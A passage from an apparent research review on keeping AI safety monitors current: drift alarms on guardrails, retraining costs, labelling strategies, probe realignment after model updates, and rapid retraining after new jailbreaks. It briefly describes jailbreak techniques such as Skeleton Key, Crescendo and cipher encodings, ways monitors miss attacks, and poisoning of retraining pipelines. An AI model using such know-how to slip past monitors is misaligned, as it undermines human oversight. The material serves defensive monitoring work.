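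*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this detector with two others. One draws a boundary around most of an earlier batch and checks how many new samples fall outside it. The other, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The table gives the results for a small neural network, with detector settings that balance accuracy against savings.

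| Schedule | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| One model, never retrained | 82.5% | All |
| New model for every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Triggered by clustering | 94.8% | 58% |
| Triggered by the boundary method | 94.9% | 65% |
| Triggered by the statistical test | 93.8% | 69% |

These results don't contradict Dasari's, because the experiments measured different things. The malware studies compared triggers with a calendar that retrained as often as possible, and measured how much retraining an operator could skip. Dasari gave every rule the same maximum number of retrains and measured how well each rule used them.

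The malware studies did not test a fixed schedule with less frequent retraining. Retraining on every third batch would have avoided about 67% of the retraining runs, a reduction similar to that of the boundary method and the statistical test. If that schedule had been equally accurate, the detectors would have added nothing. Mishra and Stamp's detector triggered retraining for about three batches in five, so it did little to identify when retraining was most needed.

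The triggers also had no fixed retraining budget, so false alarms made them less efficient but could not prevent a necessary retrain later. Each new model was available immediately, so no delay blocked the next retrain. Because the detectors examined the programs' features instead of the classifier's errors, they could raise an alarm without labels, although retraining still required them.

In the second study, Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each model on the same samples they used to test it, because each batch was so small, and they describe the results as an upper bound. This particularly favours training on every batch, since each model is then tested only on the samples used to tune it. They also used the test results to choose the detector settings, which favours the triggers. An operator would have to choose those settings before knowing how the malware would change.

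### Detecting shift in safety classifiers

Leong tested a label-free alarm on actual safety classifiers. The four models were two small classifiers with 86 million parameters each and two guardrails based on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The detector compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its scores at the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

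D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. For example, if half of the reference scores but only a fifth of the recent ones are below 0.1, D is at least 0.3. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams without shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as rephrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks, or requests with machine-generated suffixes. The detector raised an alarm on all 800 streams. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, these correct alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change.

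The alarm's speed depended on both the classifier and the type of change. After a switch to rephrased requests, the alarm took 28 prompts for one of the small classifiers and 86 for ShieldGemma. After a switch to machine-generated suffixes, it took 37 prompts for the same small classifier and 28 for ShieldGemma. An operator with several monitors should therefore test the alarm on each one.

These changes were much easier to detect than a new jailbreak would be on most services, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the detector caught at least 80% of the shifts only once about 20% of the traffic was new. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, took about 930 prompts to detect a new source that made up 4% of the traffic, but its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 7% in one run and 100%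 in another. Even 4% is 40 times the share in the earlier example of a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong switched to a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

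A bigger problem is that the scores can change, and set off an alarm, without the classifier becoming less accurate. If a well-known jailbreak suddenly becomes popular and the classifier catches every copy, its scores will change sharply even though it needs no retraining. Dasari found a similar mismatch in a dataset of credit card transactions. At the midpoint, 190 of the 428 features had shifted, but the classifier's performance did not consistently get worse.

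The detector can also miss a failing classifier. Leong tested 22 attacks that one of the small classifiers had wrongly given low scores. The alarm on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Llama Guard gave most of the same attacks high scores, and an alarm on its scores fired in 14 of the 40 runs. Monitoring a second classifier's scores may therefore help, but the evidence is weak because all 40 runs used the same 22 attacks.

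Given both kinds of mistake, a label-free alarm is a better reason to label some recent prompts than to retrain immediately. The labels would show whether the monitor has become less accurate, and if it has, the team could train on them.

### Schedules for monitors with late labels

Continuous updating worked best in Dasari's study, but most monitors can't use it because it needs a correct label immediately after every prediction, and their labels arrive late or never. Updating on the monitor's own predictions avoids the wait but brings back the problems of self-labelling. Dasari's results for frozen classifiers are therefore more relevant to monitors, although a linear classifier is closer to a probe than to a guardrail built on a language model. Dasari also warns that larger models may respond differently to small updates.

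The type of drift differs too. The synthetic data have real drift, in which the correct labels change, while new jailbreaks usually cause virtual drift. An outdated monitor may therefore lose less accuracy than Dasari's frozen classifier did. In the jailbreak replay, weekly and monthly retraining on true labels worked equally well.

Late labels slow down both schedules. Suppose labels take two weeks to arrive and a new monitor takes another week to train and release. Under either schedule, the newest labelled prompts will be three weeks old when the monitor goes into use. An error threshold also cannot respond to a new attack during the first two weeks. If a label-free alarm detected the attack, reviewers could label the most suspicious prompts on the first day.

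However, faster labels do not always improve results. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a system that could retrain, alert a person or return to an earlier model, with labels arriving after 0, 200 or 800 steps. Removing the longest delay improved the system's overall score on one group of data streams but made it much worse on another. An operator should therefore test a retraining rule on its own past traffic, with realistic label delays, before relying on it. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare standard rules with a policy that learns when to retrain.

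Error triggers also need to track missed attacks and false alarms separately, because harmful prompts are so rare that missing more of them barely changes the overall error rate. In the earlier example, a jailbreak cuts the true positive rate from 90% to 50%. At the 1% false positive setting, this raises the overall error rate only from 1.009% to 1.049%, too little for a threshold on overall error to detect, because false alarms make up nearly all the errors.

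Rare cases can also cause too many alarms. Only 3.5% of the card transactions were fraudulent, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. Dasari attributes this to the unstable error rate that such imbalanced data produce.

The combination that Glerean describes, a regular schedule with extra retrains after detected drift, remains largely untested, and Dasari suggests it as a topic for future work. The failures in the simulations suggest that a team trying it should keep a separate budget for the extra retrains and set a minimum gap between them. False alarms then could not use up the scheduled retrains, which would still correct gradual changes that the detector missed.

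## Measured costs of labels, computing and energy

An operator choosing between schedules needs to know what each update costs and what it costs to wait. The yearly cost of a schedule with N updates is

C(N) = N × (L + T + V) + H(N)

L, T and V are the costs of labelling, training and validation for each update. H(N) is the harm from attacks that succeed only because the monitor is out of date. More updates raise the total cost of updating and lower H(N).

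### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose each update costs $3,000: $1,000 to label 500 prompts, $200 for training and $1,800 for validation, mostly staff time. Suppose too that the number of attacks a monitor misses per day rises by half an attack for each day since its last update, so a ten-day-old monitor misses five more attacks a day than a new one. With N updates a year, the monitor's average age is half the interval between updates, or 365/(2N) days. It therefore misses an extra 365 × 0.5 × 365/(2N) attacks a year, or about 33,300/N.

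| Invented figures, per year | Weekly updates | Monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling, training and validation | $156,000 | $36,000 |
| Extra missed attacks | 640 | 2,776 |
| Total cost if each miss does $20 of harm | $169,000 | $92,000 |
| Total cost if each miss does $100 of harm | $220,000 | $314,000 |

Weekly updates cost $120,000 more and prevent about 2,135 missed attacks, so they are worth it if each miss does more than about $56 of harm. If h is the harm per miss, g the daily growth in misses and K the cost of an update, the cheapest schedule has 365 × √(hg/2K) updates a year. That is 15 updates at $20 of harm per miss and only 33 at $100, because the number of updates grows with the square root of the harm.

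The harm per missed attack is the hardest figure to estimate, and for weapons-related misuse any estimate would be little more than a guess. But the operator can calculate the break-even harm and judge whether a typical missed attack is clearly worse.

The example also assumes that every update needs its own 500 labels. If the operator labels a fixed share of all traffic, the yearly labelling bill is the same under both schedules, and weekly updates cost more only because of training and validation.

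### Which cases to label

Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, measured how far an operator can cut labelling. Their classifier recognises 21 types of connected household device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from records of the devices' network connections. They trained it on data from late 2021, then replayed 3.4 million connections from 2022 and 2023 one week at a time. For each week, they tested the classifier, labelled some of that week's connections, added them to all the earlier training data and trained a new classifier.

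Labelling everything took about 33,000 labels a week and prevented almost all the loss in accuracy. To reduce this number, Azizi and colleagues built a drift detector that learns the usual values of 22 features for each type of device. It flags a connection if any feature's value is among the rarest 1% for the type of device that the classifier named. When they left the classifier and detector unchanged, the detector flagged 77% of the connections that the classifier misidentified, but also about half of those that the classifier identified correctly.

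The table compares ways of choosing what to label. F1 is averaged over the device types.

| Connections labelled | Labels per week | Share of traffic | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those the detector flagged | about 870 | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| Random sample, as large as the number flagged | about 3,300 | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| Random sample, fixed rate | about 33 | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Random sample, rate adjusted to the number flagged | about 27 | 0.083% | 0.893 |
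| Random sample, rate varied by chance | about 16 | 0.05% | 0.880 |
| Those the classifier was least confident about | about 33 | 0.1% | 0.885 |

Labelling only the flagged connections did not restore full accuracy because those connections covered only some of the new patterns. In the week of 30 July 2022, the F1 for one smart speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446. After the classifier trained on that week's flagged connections, its F1 for the speaker fell again, to 0.389. The speaker's other new connections had values within the usual ranges, so the detector did not flag them, nobody labelled them, and neither the classifier nor the detector could learn from them. The detector also flagged fewer connections over time, leaving even more new patterns unlabelled.

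The first two rows of the table are not a fair comparison, since the random sample had almost four times as many labels. The label counts diverged because the detector kept flagging more connections when it learned from random samples. But training on a random sample of only 33 connections a week came within two F1 points of training on the flagged connections, which used 27 times as many labels. If F1 rises steadily with each tenfold increase in random labels, a random sample of 870 would score about 0.945, well above the 0.917 for flagged connections.

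Random selection also beat selecting the least confident predictions at the same 0.1% budget. Keeping only uncertain cases reduced detection in the jailbreak replay as well, although the detector supplied its own labels there.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that a drift detector should decide how many cases to label, not which ones. The evidence for adjusting the number is weaker. The adjusted rate used 17% fewer labels than a fixed rate of 0.1% and gave a similar F1, but they did not test a fixed rate of 0.083%, which would use about the same number of labels as the adjusted rate. Linear interpolation between the results at 0.05% and 0.1% gives an estimated F1 of 0.891 at that rate. The adjusted method scored 0.893, and the difference is within its run-to-run variation.

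Purely random sampling would also work badly for most AI monitors. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 33 prompts a week would include a harmful one about every 30 weeks. A more practical plan is to label some high-scoring prompts, where harmful cases are more common, and a random sample of the rest, which can reveal attacks that the monitor scores too low.

Language models can do some of the labelling. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies label 32,460 conversations. All three agreed on 62%, so people had to judge only the other 12,327. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe entirely on labels from a language model. They queried the model several times for each passage and left the passage unlabelled if the answers conflicted. Detection was still improving at about a million labelled passages,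 far more than most teams could pay people to label. Machine labelling replaces staff time with computing, but people may never see an error that all the models share.

### Old data and unnecessary updates

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues measured the electricity used to keep three failure-prediction models up to date. One predicts hard-disk failures at the storage company Backblaze, and the other two predict failed computing jobs at Alibaba and Google. All three are random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained each model on the first half of its dataset, then replayed the second half, retraining monthly for Backblaze, weekly for Alibaba and daily for Google. The energy figures include the search for good model settings before each training run, but not data preparation.

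Scheduled retraining on only a recent window of data used almost 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. With the window, AUC was the same for Backblaze, about one point higher for Alibaba, and up to 1.5 points lower for Google. The drop for Google is possibly because that dataset covers only 29 days and the model needed more examples.

The saving should be larger over longer periods, because training on all past data makes each update more expensive than the last. Suppose a team starts with four weeks of data and adds one week at every update. The first update trains on five weeks of data and the 52nd on 56. Over the year, the team processes 1,586 weeks' worth of data, compared with 208 if it always uses the latest four weeks. In the second year, the full-history total rises to 4,290 while the other stays at 208. In general, N updates process

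N × D + W × N(N + 1)/2

where D is the initial amount of data and W the amount added each time. The second term grows with the square of the number of updates. The energy tests were too short to show much of this growth. The Backblaze model, for example, started with six months of data and ran for another six, so its training set could at most double.

A team that trains on a recent window could limit forgetting by adding a fixed-size sample of older attacks, which would still keep the resources needed for each update steady.

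Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by a drift detector. They tried three versions of the detector, comparing the distributions of all the input features, only the most important ones, or a compressed combination. The table gives the energy used with a recent window and the best version of the detector for each dataset.

| Model | Test period | Scheduled | Triggered | Saving |
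|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 6 months | 6.3 kJ | 5.9 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba | 1 month | 191.3 kJ | 106.9 kJ | 44% |
| Google | 2 weeks | 427.0 kJ | 393.7 kJ | 8% |

These savings came without a loss in AUC, but the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results. The version that used all the features was best for Google, but on Alibaba it never triggered a retrain, and AUC was at least four points lower than with the other methods. The other two versions triggered retraining so often on Google that they used more energy than retraining every day. The detectors used less than 4% of the energy, so nearly all the difference in energy use came from how often they triggered a retrain.

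The energy use is also tiny. At the scheduled rate, the Google model would use about 11.1 megajoules (3 kilowatt-hours) a year, which costs roughly a dollar. For a model this small, skipping an unnecessary update mainly saves labels and validation time. Fine-tuning a language model takes far more energy, but Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did not test one.

### Adding a specialist classifier

Retraining only part of a system can also reduce the resources an update needs. Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard, a guardrail in which a router selects which of five specialist classifiers should check each conversation. The classifiers cover misbehaviour by AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. The router can select several classifiers, or none if the conversation seems safe. Each selected classifier identifies any violations in its area,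 and the system combines the results.

When a new type of threat appears, the team trains a new specialist and leaves the old ones unchanged. It then updates the router on a 20% sample of the data from all areas, old and new. The specialists have only 0.6 billion parameters each, but in four of the five areas they did better than a single general guardrail of the same size. The largest gain was in detecting agent misbehaviour (an F1 of 94.4 against 80.6). Specialists with 8 billion parameters were only slightly better on average.

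The table compares RouteGuard with single guardrails fine-tuned on the same data. Accuracy is the share of examples correctly classified as safe or unsafe. F1 measures how well the type of harm is identified, averaged over 15 types.

| | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, unseen sources | F1, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 70.5 | 81.5% | 19.2 |
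| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88.2% | 68.8 | 84.8% | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.2% | 71.0 | 87.1% | 30.4 |

RouteGuard was no better in practice on familiar sources, but it had a clear advantage in accuracy on unseen ones.

To test forgetting, Mo and colleagues introduced the five areas one after another. Single guardrails fine-tuned on each new area got worse at naming types of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from the router's access to old examples. A single guardrail might also forget less if it trained on a 20% sample of earlier data.

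Mo and colleagues did not measure the computing saved, but a rough estimate is possible if the computing needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter guardrail on all the data would then take 8 units. Updating a router of that size on 20% of the data would take 1.6 units, and training a new specialist would take at most 0.6. The total is at most 2.2 units, a little over a quarter of what full retraining would take, and most of it is for the router.

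RouteGuard reduces other requirements less or not at all. Its 8-billion-parameter router still reads every conversation, so it needs at least as much computing as a single guardrail of that size. The team also has to retest old threats after every update, because RouteGuard will miss an attack if the router stops sending it to the right specialist, even if that specialist can still detect it. As with rotation, the team has several models to maintain.

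### Cheaper monitors to run and retrain

The cost formula leaves out the computing needed to run the monitor, because it is the same for weekly and monthly updates. This computing can still be the largest cost on a busy service. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, explores reducing that cost by reusing computation that the watched model has already done. It compares probes, partly retrained models and separate classifiers as detectors of requests for help with biological weapons.

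The partly retrained monitor shares all the watched model's earlier layers but has its own version of the final layer, trained to answer "harmful" or "not". The original final layer still produces the normal replies. The best probe gives every token a score sₜ and calculates a moving average, mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁. The prompt's score is the highest average, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a long prompt. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

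| Monitor | Extra computing, as a share of the watched model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a separate classifier that costs 25% |

The overhead figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because the model's design is confidential. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. All the monitors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The test included about 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack other classifiers, but nobody tried to attack these monitors directly, so they may be weaker against an attacker who does.

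The researchers also used the low-compute monitors as a first filter for one that needs more compute. If the first monitor uses c₁ compute per prompt and passes a share f of harmless prompts to a second that uses c₂, the average compute per harmless prompt is c₁ + f × c₂. A probe that uses 0.1% of the watched model's compute and passes 5% of prompts to a monitor as large as that model would bring the total to 5.1% of the model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold this way without a significant loss in detection.

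The first filter has to use very little computing because it processes all traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues first used a filter that needed about a third as much computing per request as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. This filter accounted for 77% of the system's computing. The final system, which used a probe as the filter, needed an eighth as much computing in total.

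A small amount of extra computing can still slow a service down. When Alfano and colleagues' probe shared a graphics processor with the model it monitored, output fell by 4.8% with 64 users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor nearly eliminated the loss of output, but the service then needed five processors instead of four.

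A monitor that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train. Kramár and colleagues found that adding very long prompts to a probe's training data made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. A better probe design, trained only on shorter prompts, had a weighted error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long ones. They also trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the best run, but this typically lowered the error by only 0.3 points. Switching from the simplest design to the best lowered it by 3.9 points, so trying several designs is a better first use of a limited budget than repeating runs.

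Much of the computing needed to train a probe goes to collecting activations. Alfano and colleagues had to run 2.1 billion tokens of training data through a 501-billion-parameter model to fit their small probe. Kramár and colleagues save the activations to disk, so they can train new probes without running the model again. A weekly update then requires running the monitored model only on that week's new examples, as long as that model has not changed.

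## Retraining after a new attack or a change in the watched model

A monitor may need an update, regardless of its schedule, when a new attack gets past it or the watched model changes. These cases need different repairs. If a new attack gets through, the monitor's training data lack the right examples. The examples may still be good after a model update, but a probe's weights may no longer fit the model's activations.

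### Learning from a few examples of a new attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that attackers had broken even strong new defences within hours of their release. Instead of trying to build a monitor that resists every jailbreak, they proposed finding the ones that succeed and quickly blocking others like them. Their best method has four steps:

1. A check on the model's replies identifies a few successful jailbreaks.
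2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each one and writes variants that use it to make other harmful requests.
3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier that screens incoming prompts, using the examples, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful reply only after sending it, for instance because the check takes too long. The first attacks therefore succeed, and the developer tries to stop later ones.

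One benchmark uses six types of jailbreak. For each type, the developer sees a few examples of one version, then faces new prompts from that version and from a variant not in the examples.

| Type of jailbreak | Version observed | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the prompt | Adds translation and misspelling |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
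| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to give a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to start by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

The watched models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each behind the guardrail Llama Guard 2. Another language model made 1,000 attempts at variants of each strategy. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results:

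- fine-tuning the guardrail, as in the steps above
- showing the guardrail the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning
- having a language model write text patterns, and blocking any prompt that matches one
- adding a short reminder to prompts that resemble a known attack, to help the watched model resist it

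Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced attack success more than 240-fold on the observed versions and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. With those reductions, a jailbreak that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time, and a variant of it about 3%. Text patterns also reduced success more than 15-fold on the observed versions, but they did much worse on the variants, where a change in wording can be enough to avoid a pattern.

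Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guardrail on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With the full set of variants, this fell to 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily across the range of 8 to 405 billion parameters.

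### What the benchmark leaves out

The unseen variants closely resemble the attacks in the training data. Morse code differs from ASCII codes, but both are encodings, so the 15-fold reduction does not show how well the guardrail would do against a seventh attack strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks to get around it.

False alarms may be more common than the benchmark suggests. Fine-tuning barely increased refusals of harmless test prompts, but those prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may partly have adapted to WildChat. Ordinary chat also contains few harmless messages in Morse code, and a classifier trained on a new attack without harmless examples in the same format can start flagging the format itself, as Akhi found with encoded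 prompts.

Some of the generated variants were not harmful requests. One cipher variant decoded to a question about ensuring secure access to a network. A Skeleton Key variant that was supposed to be about a bomb was instead about making a household device for warning the community in an emergency. Training a monitor to treat many such prompts as attacks could increase false alarms. The benchmark does not measure forgetting, so a developer would need to retest the monitor on older threats separately.

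Retraining after a new attack works better against harms that take time to carry out. If an attacker needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, a developer who responds within a day can prevent most of the damage, but the response comes too late if the attacker needs only a single answer. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outside researchers to report jailbreaks, so that developers get their first examples from people who mean no harm.

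### Finding attacks sooner

Later systems change where the examples come from or what starts an update. *GuardrailAgent* searches the web for jailbreak prompts, research papers and community write-ups, so it can add an attack to its store before anyone tries that attack on the service. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail continuously against an automated attacker that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe cases across nine benchmarks, more than any guardrail it was compared with. An automated attacker can supply examples before a real incident occurs, but real attackers may use different jailbreaks.

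*AdaptiveGuard* starts an update when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is the list of numbers that represents the prompt, μ is the average for known prompts, and Σ describes how known prompts vary around that average. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if it differs from the average in ways that known prompts rarely do. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that a harmful prompt that looks like ordinary traffic never triggers an update.

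### Checking examples before training

*Rapid Poison* found in 2026 that attackers can corrupt automatic pipelines such as Rapid Response through the examples the pipelines collect. It notes that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in production.

Developers can reduce this risk by confirming and screening examples before training on them. Checking the original examples by hand takes little time, because the method can work with one example per strategy. These checks matter most, since one bad example could become hundreds of bad training prompts. The variants need screening too, because some in Peng and colleagues' experiment were faulty even though nobody was attacking the pipeline.

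Screening will miss some bad examples, so the new classifier should also pass a test before release. The test prompts should come from a fixed set that the pipeline cannot change. The developer should break down the results by topic and format, because a small average increase in errors can hide a large increase on one kind of prompt. If the new classifier fails, the developer can keep the old one running and block the new attack with a temporary rule.

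### Testing old probes on updated models

Duan tested how a probe performs when developers change the watched model but not the probe. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four monitoring tasks, at six layers and with five random samples of the training data. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and measured each probe's AUC before and after.

Five of the updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example 4 or 8 bits per weight instead of 16. This saves memory and is meant to leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged.

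The others involved fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights W and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the thin matrices have a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Three updates kept the addition separate, and three merged it into the weights. The last update used QLoRA, which trains the same kind of addition on top of a quantised model.

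The full design had 2,880 cases, but ready-made quantised versions of Gemma were not available for three of the updates, leaving 2,520. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
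| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The two LoRA rows are almost identical, as they should be, because merging hardly changes what the model computes.

The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is less clear. Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA rows average over safety training, privacy training and general instruction-following. Safety training also caused most of the damage to the harmfulness probes. Some of the difference between 43% and 54% may therefore come from what the model was trained to do.

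The results varied even more between monitoring tasks. These rates cover all twelve updates.

| The probe detects | AUC before | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantisation makes up a third of these cases but caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. With fine-tuning alone, the privacy probes must have had large drops in more than 80% of cases, and the probes in the bottom row in at most 12%. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature that fine-tuning displaces easily. One of the three LoRA training sets also taught the models to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations that the privacy probes read.

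Detection can fall by more than a small change in AUC suggests. For the harmfulness probes, AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The evidence is weaker than the number of fine-tuning cases implies, because all 1,680 come from eight trained additions, four for each model, and probes at neighbouring layers tend to fail together. Both models are small and open, the high-stakes examples are synthetic, and every probe is linear. The percentages may not hold for the largest models or for more elaborate probes.

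### Why the signal moves

When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC.

An update to the watched model can make the old probe useless even if the activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0), harmless prompts have (−1, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0). The probe gives them scores of 1 and −1. If an update rotates all the activations by 60 degrees, the scores shrink to 0.5 and −0.5. If it rotates them by 90 degrees, both scores are 0 and the probe cannot tell the prompts apart. The two activations are still as far apart as before, so a new probe with the weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

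Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues offer a related explanation in *Feature Drift*, arguing that a model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but their distribution shifts. Quantisation is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and Duan's results suggest it usually keeps the activations similar too.

Rotation alone does not ruin a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied models after distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The relevant directions had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. In the example above, a 30-degree rotation would preserve 87% of the gap between the scores.

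Shire and Kim also found much smaller losses than Duan. Across 18 tests on updates between public models, AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In their own LoRA experiments, AUC fell by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. They do not know why, but one possible reason is that they chose the layer and probe settings that worked best before the update, while Duan used the same six layers throughout. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.106. Choosing the layer carefully may prevent some of the loss, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

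In a simulation, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* added disturbances to a model's activations and found that a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who tracked confidence might not have noticed the failure.

The paper describes the disturbance as 2% of the activation's length, but its formula for random noise implies about 60%. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the activation. Random noise also pushes each prompt in a different direction, while a real update tends to move similar prompts together. The paper warns that real updates may behave differently, so the collapse to chance it reports is weak evidence for retraining from scratch every time.

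### Realigning a probe without labels

If an update moves all the activations in a consistent way, the team can move them back. Duan's realignment works like this:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old model and save the activations.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model.
3. Fit a map M that turns each new activation x′ into something close to the old activation x for the same prompt.
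4. Apply the map to all new traffic before it reaches the old probe.

The score becomes σ(w·(Mx′) + b), with the probe's original weights w and constant b. One map works for every probe that reads the same layer. The team has to save the old activations or keep the old model, because step 1 needs one of them.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, from an original 0.855. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt with itself.

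### Setting the threshold again

Duan concludes that none of the repaired probes needed its scores recalibrated. But Duan measured success by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim also froze the threshold, which they had set for a 1% false positive rate, and that rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests.

In one test, after Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The false positive rate also fell, to about a twentieth of what it had been, and AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous than a rise in false positives, because fewer alarms can look like an improvement.

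Realignment does not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 tests, nine of them on their own fine-tuned models. The false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map, and in 13 of them with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations.

Setting a new threshold worked much better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests of this method, the average false positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 0.98% and 1.02%. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the service's ordinary traffic, and nobody outside the team should be able to alter them. A new threshold also can't restore detection lost in the update. In one test, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful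 prompts before the update and only 35.1% afterward with the new threshold.

The same prompts can show whether anything needs fixing. Shire and Kim counted a case as damaged if the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing the number of stored prompts above the old threshold before and after the update identified 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUC identified only 2% of the damaged cases.

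### When a probe needs full retraining

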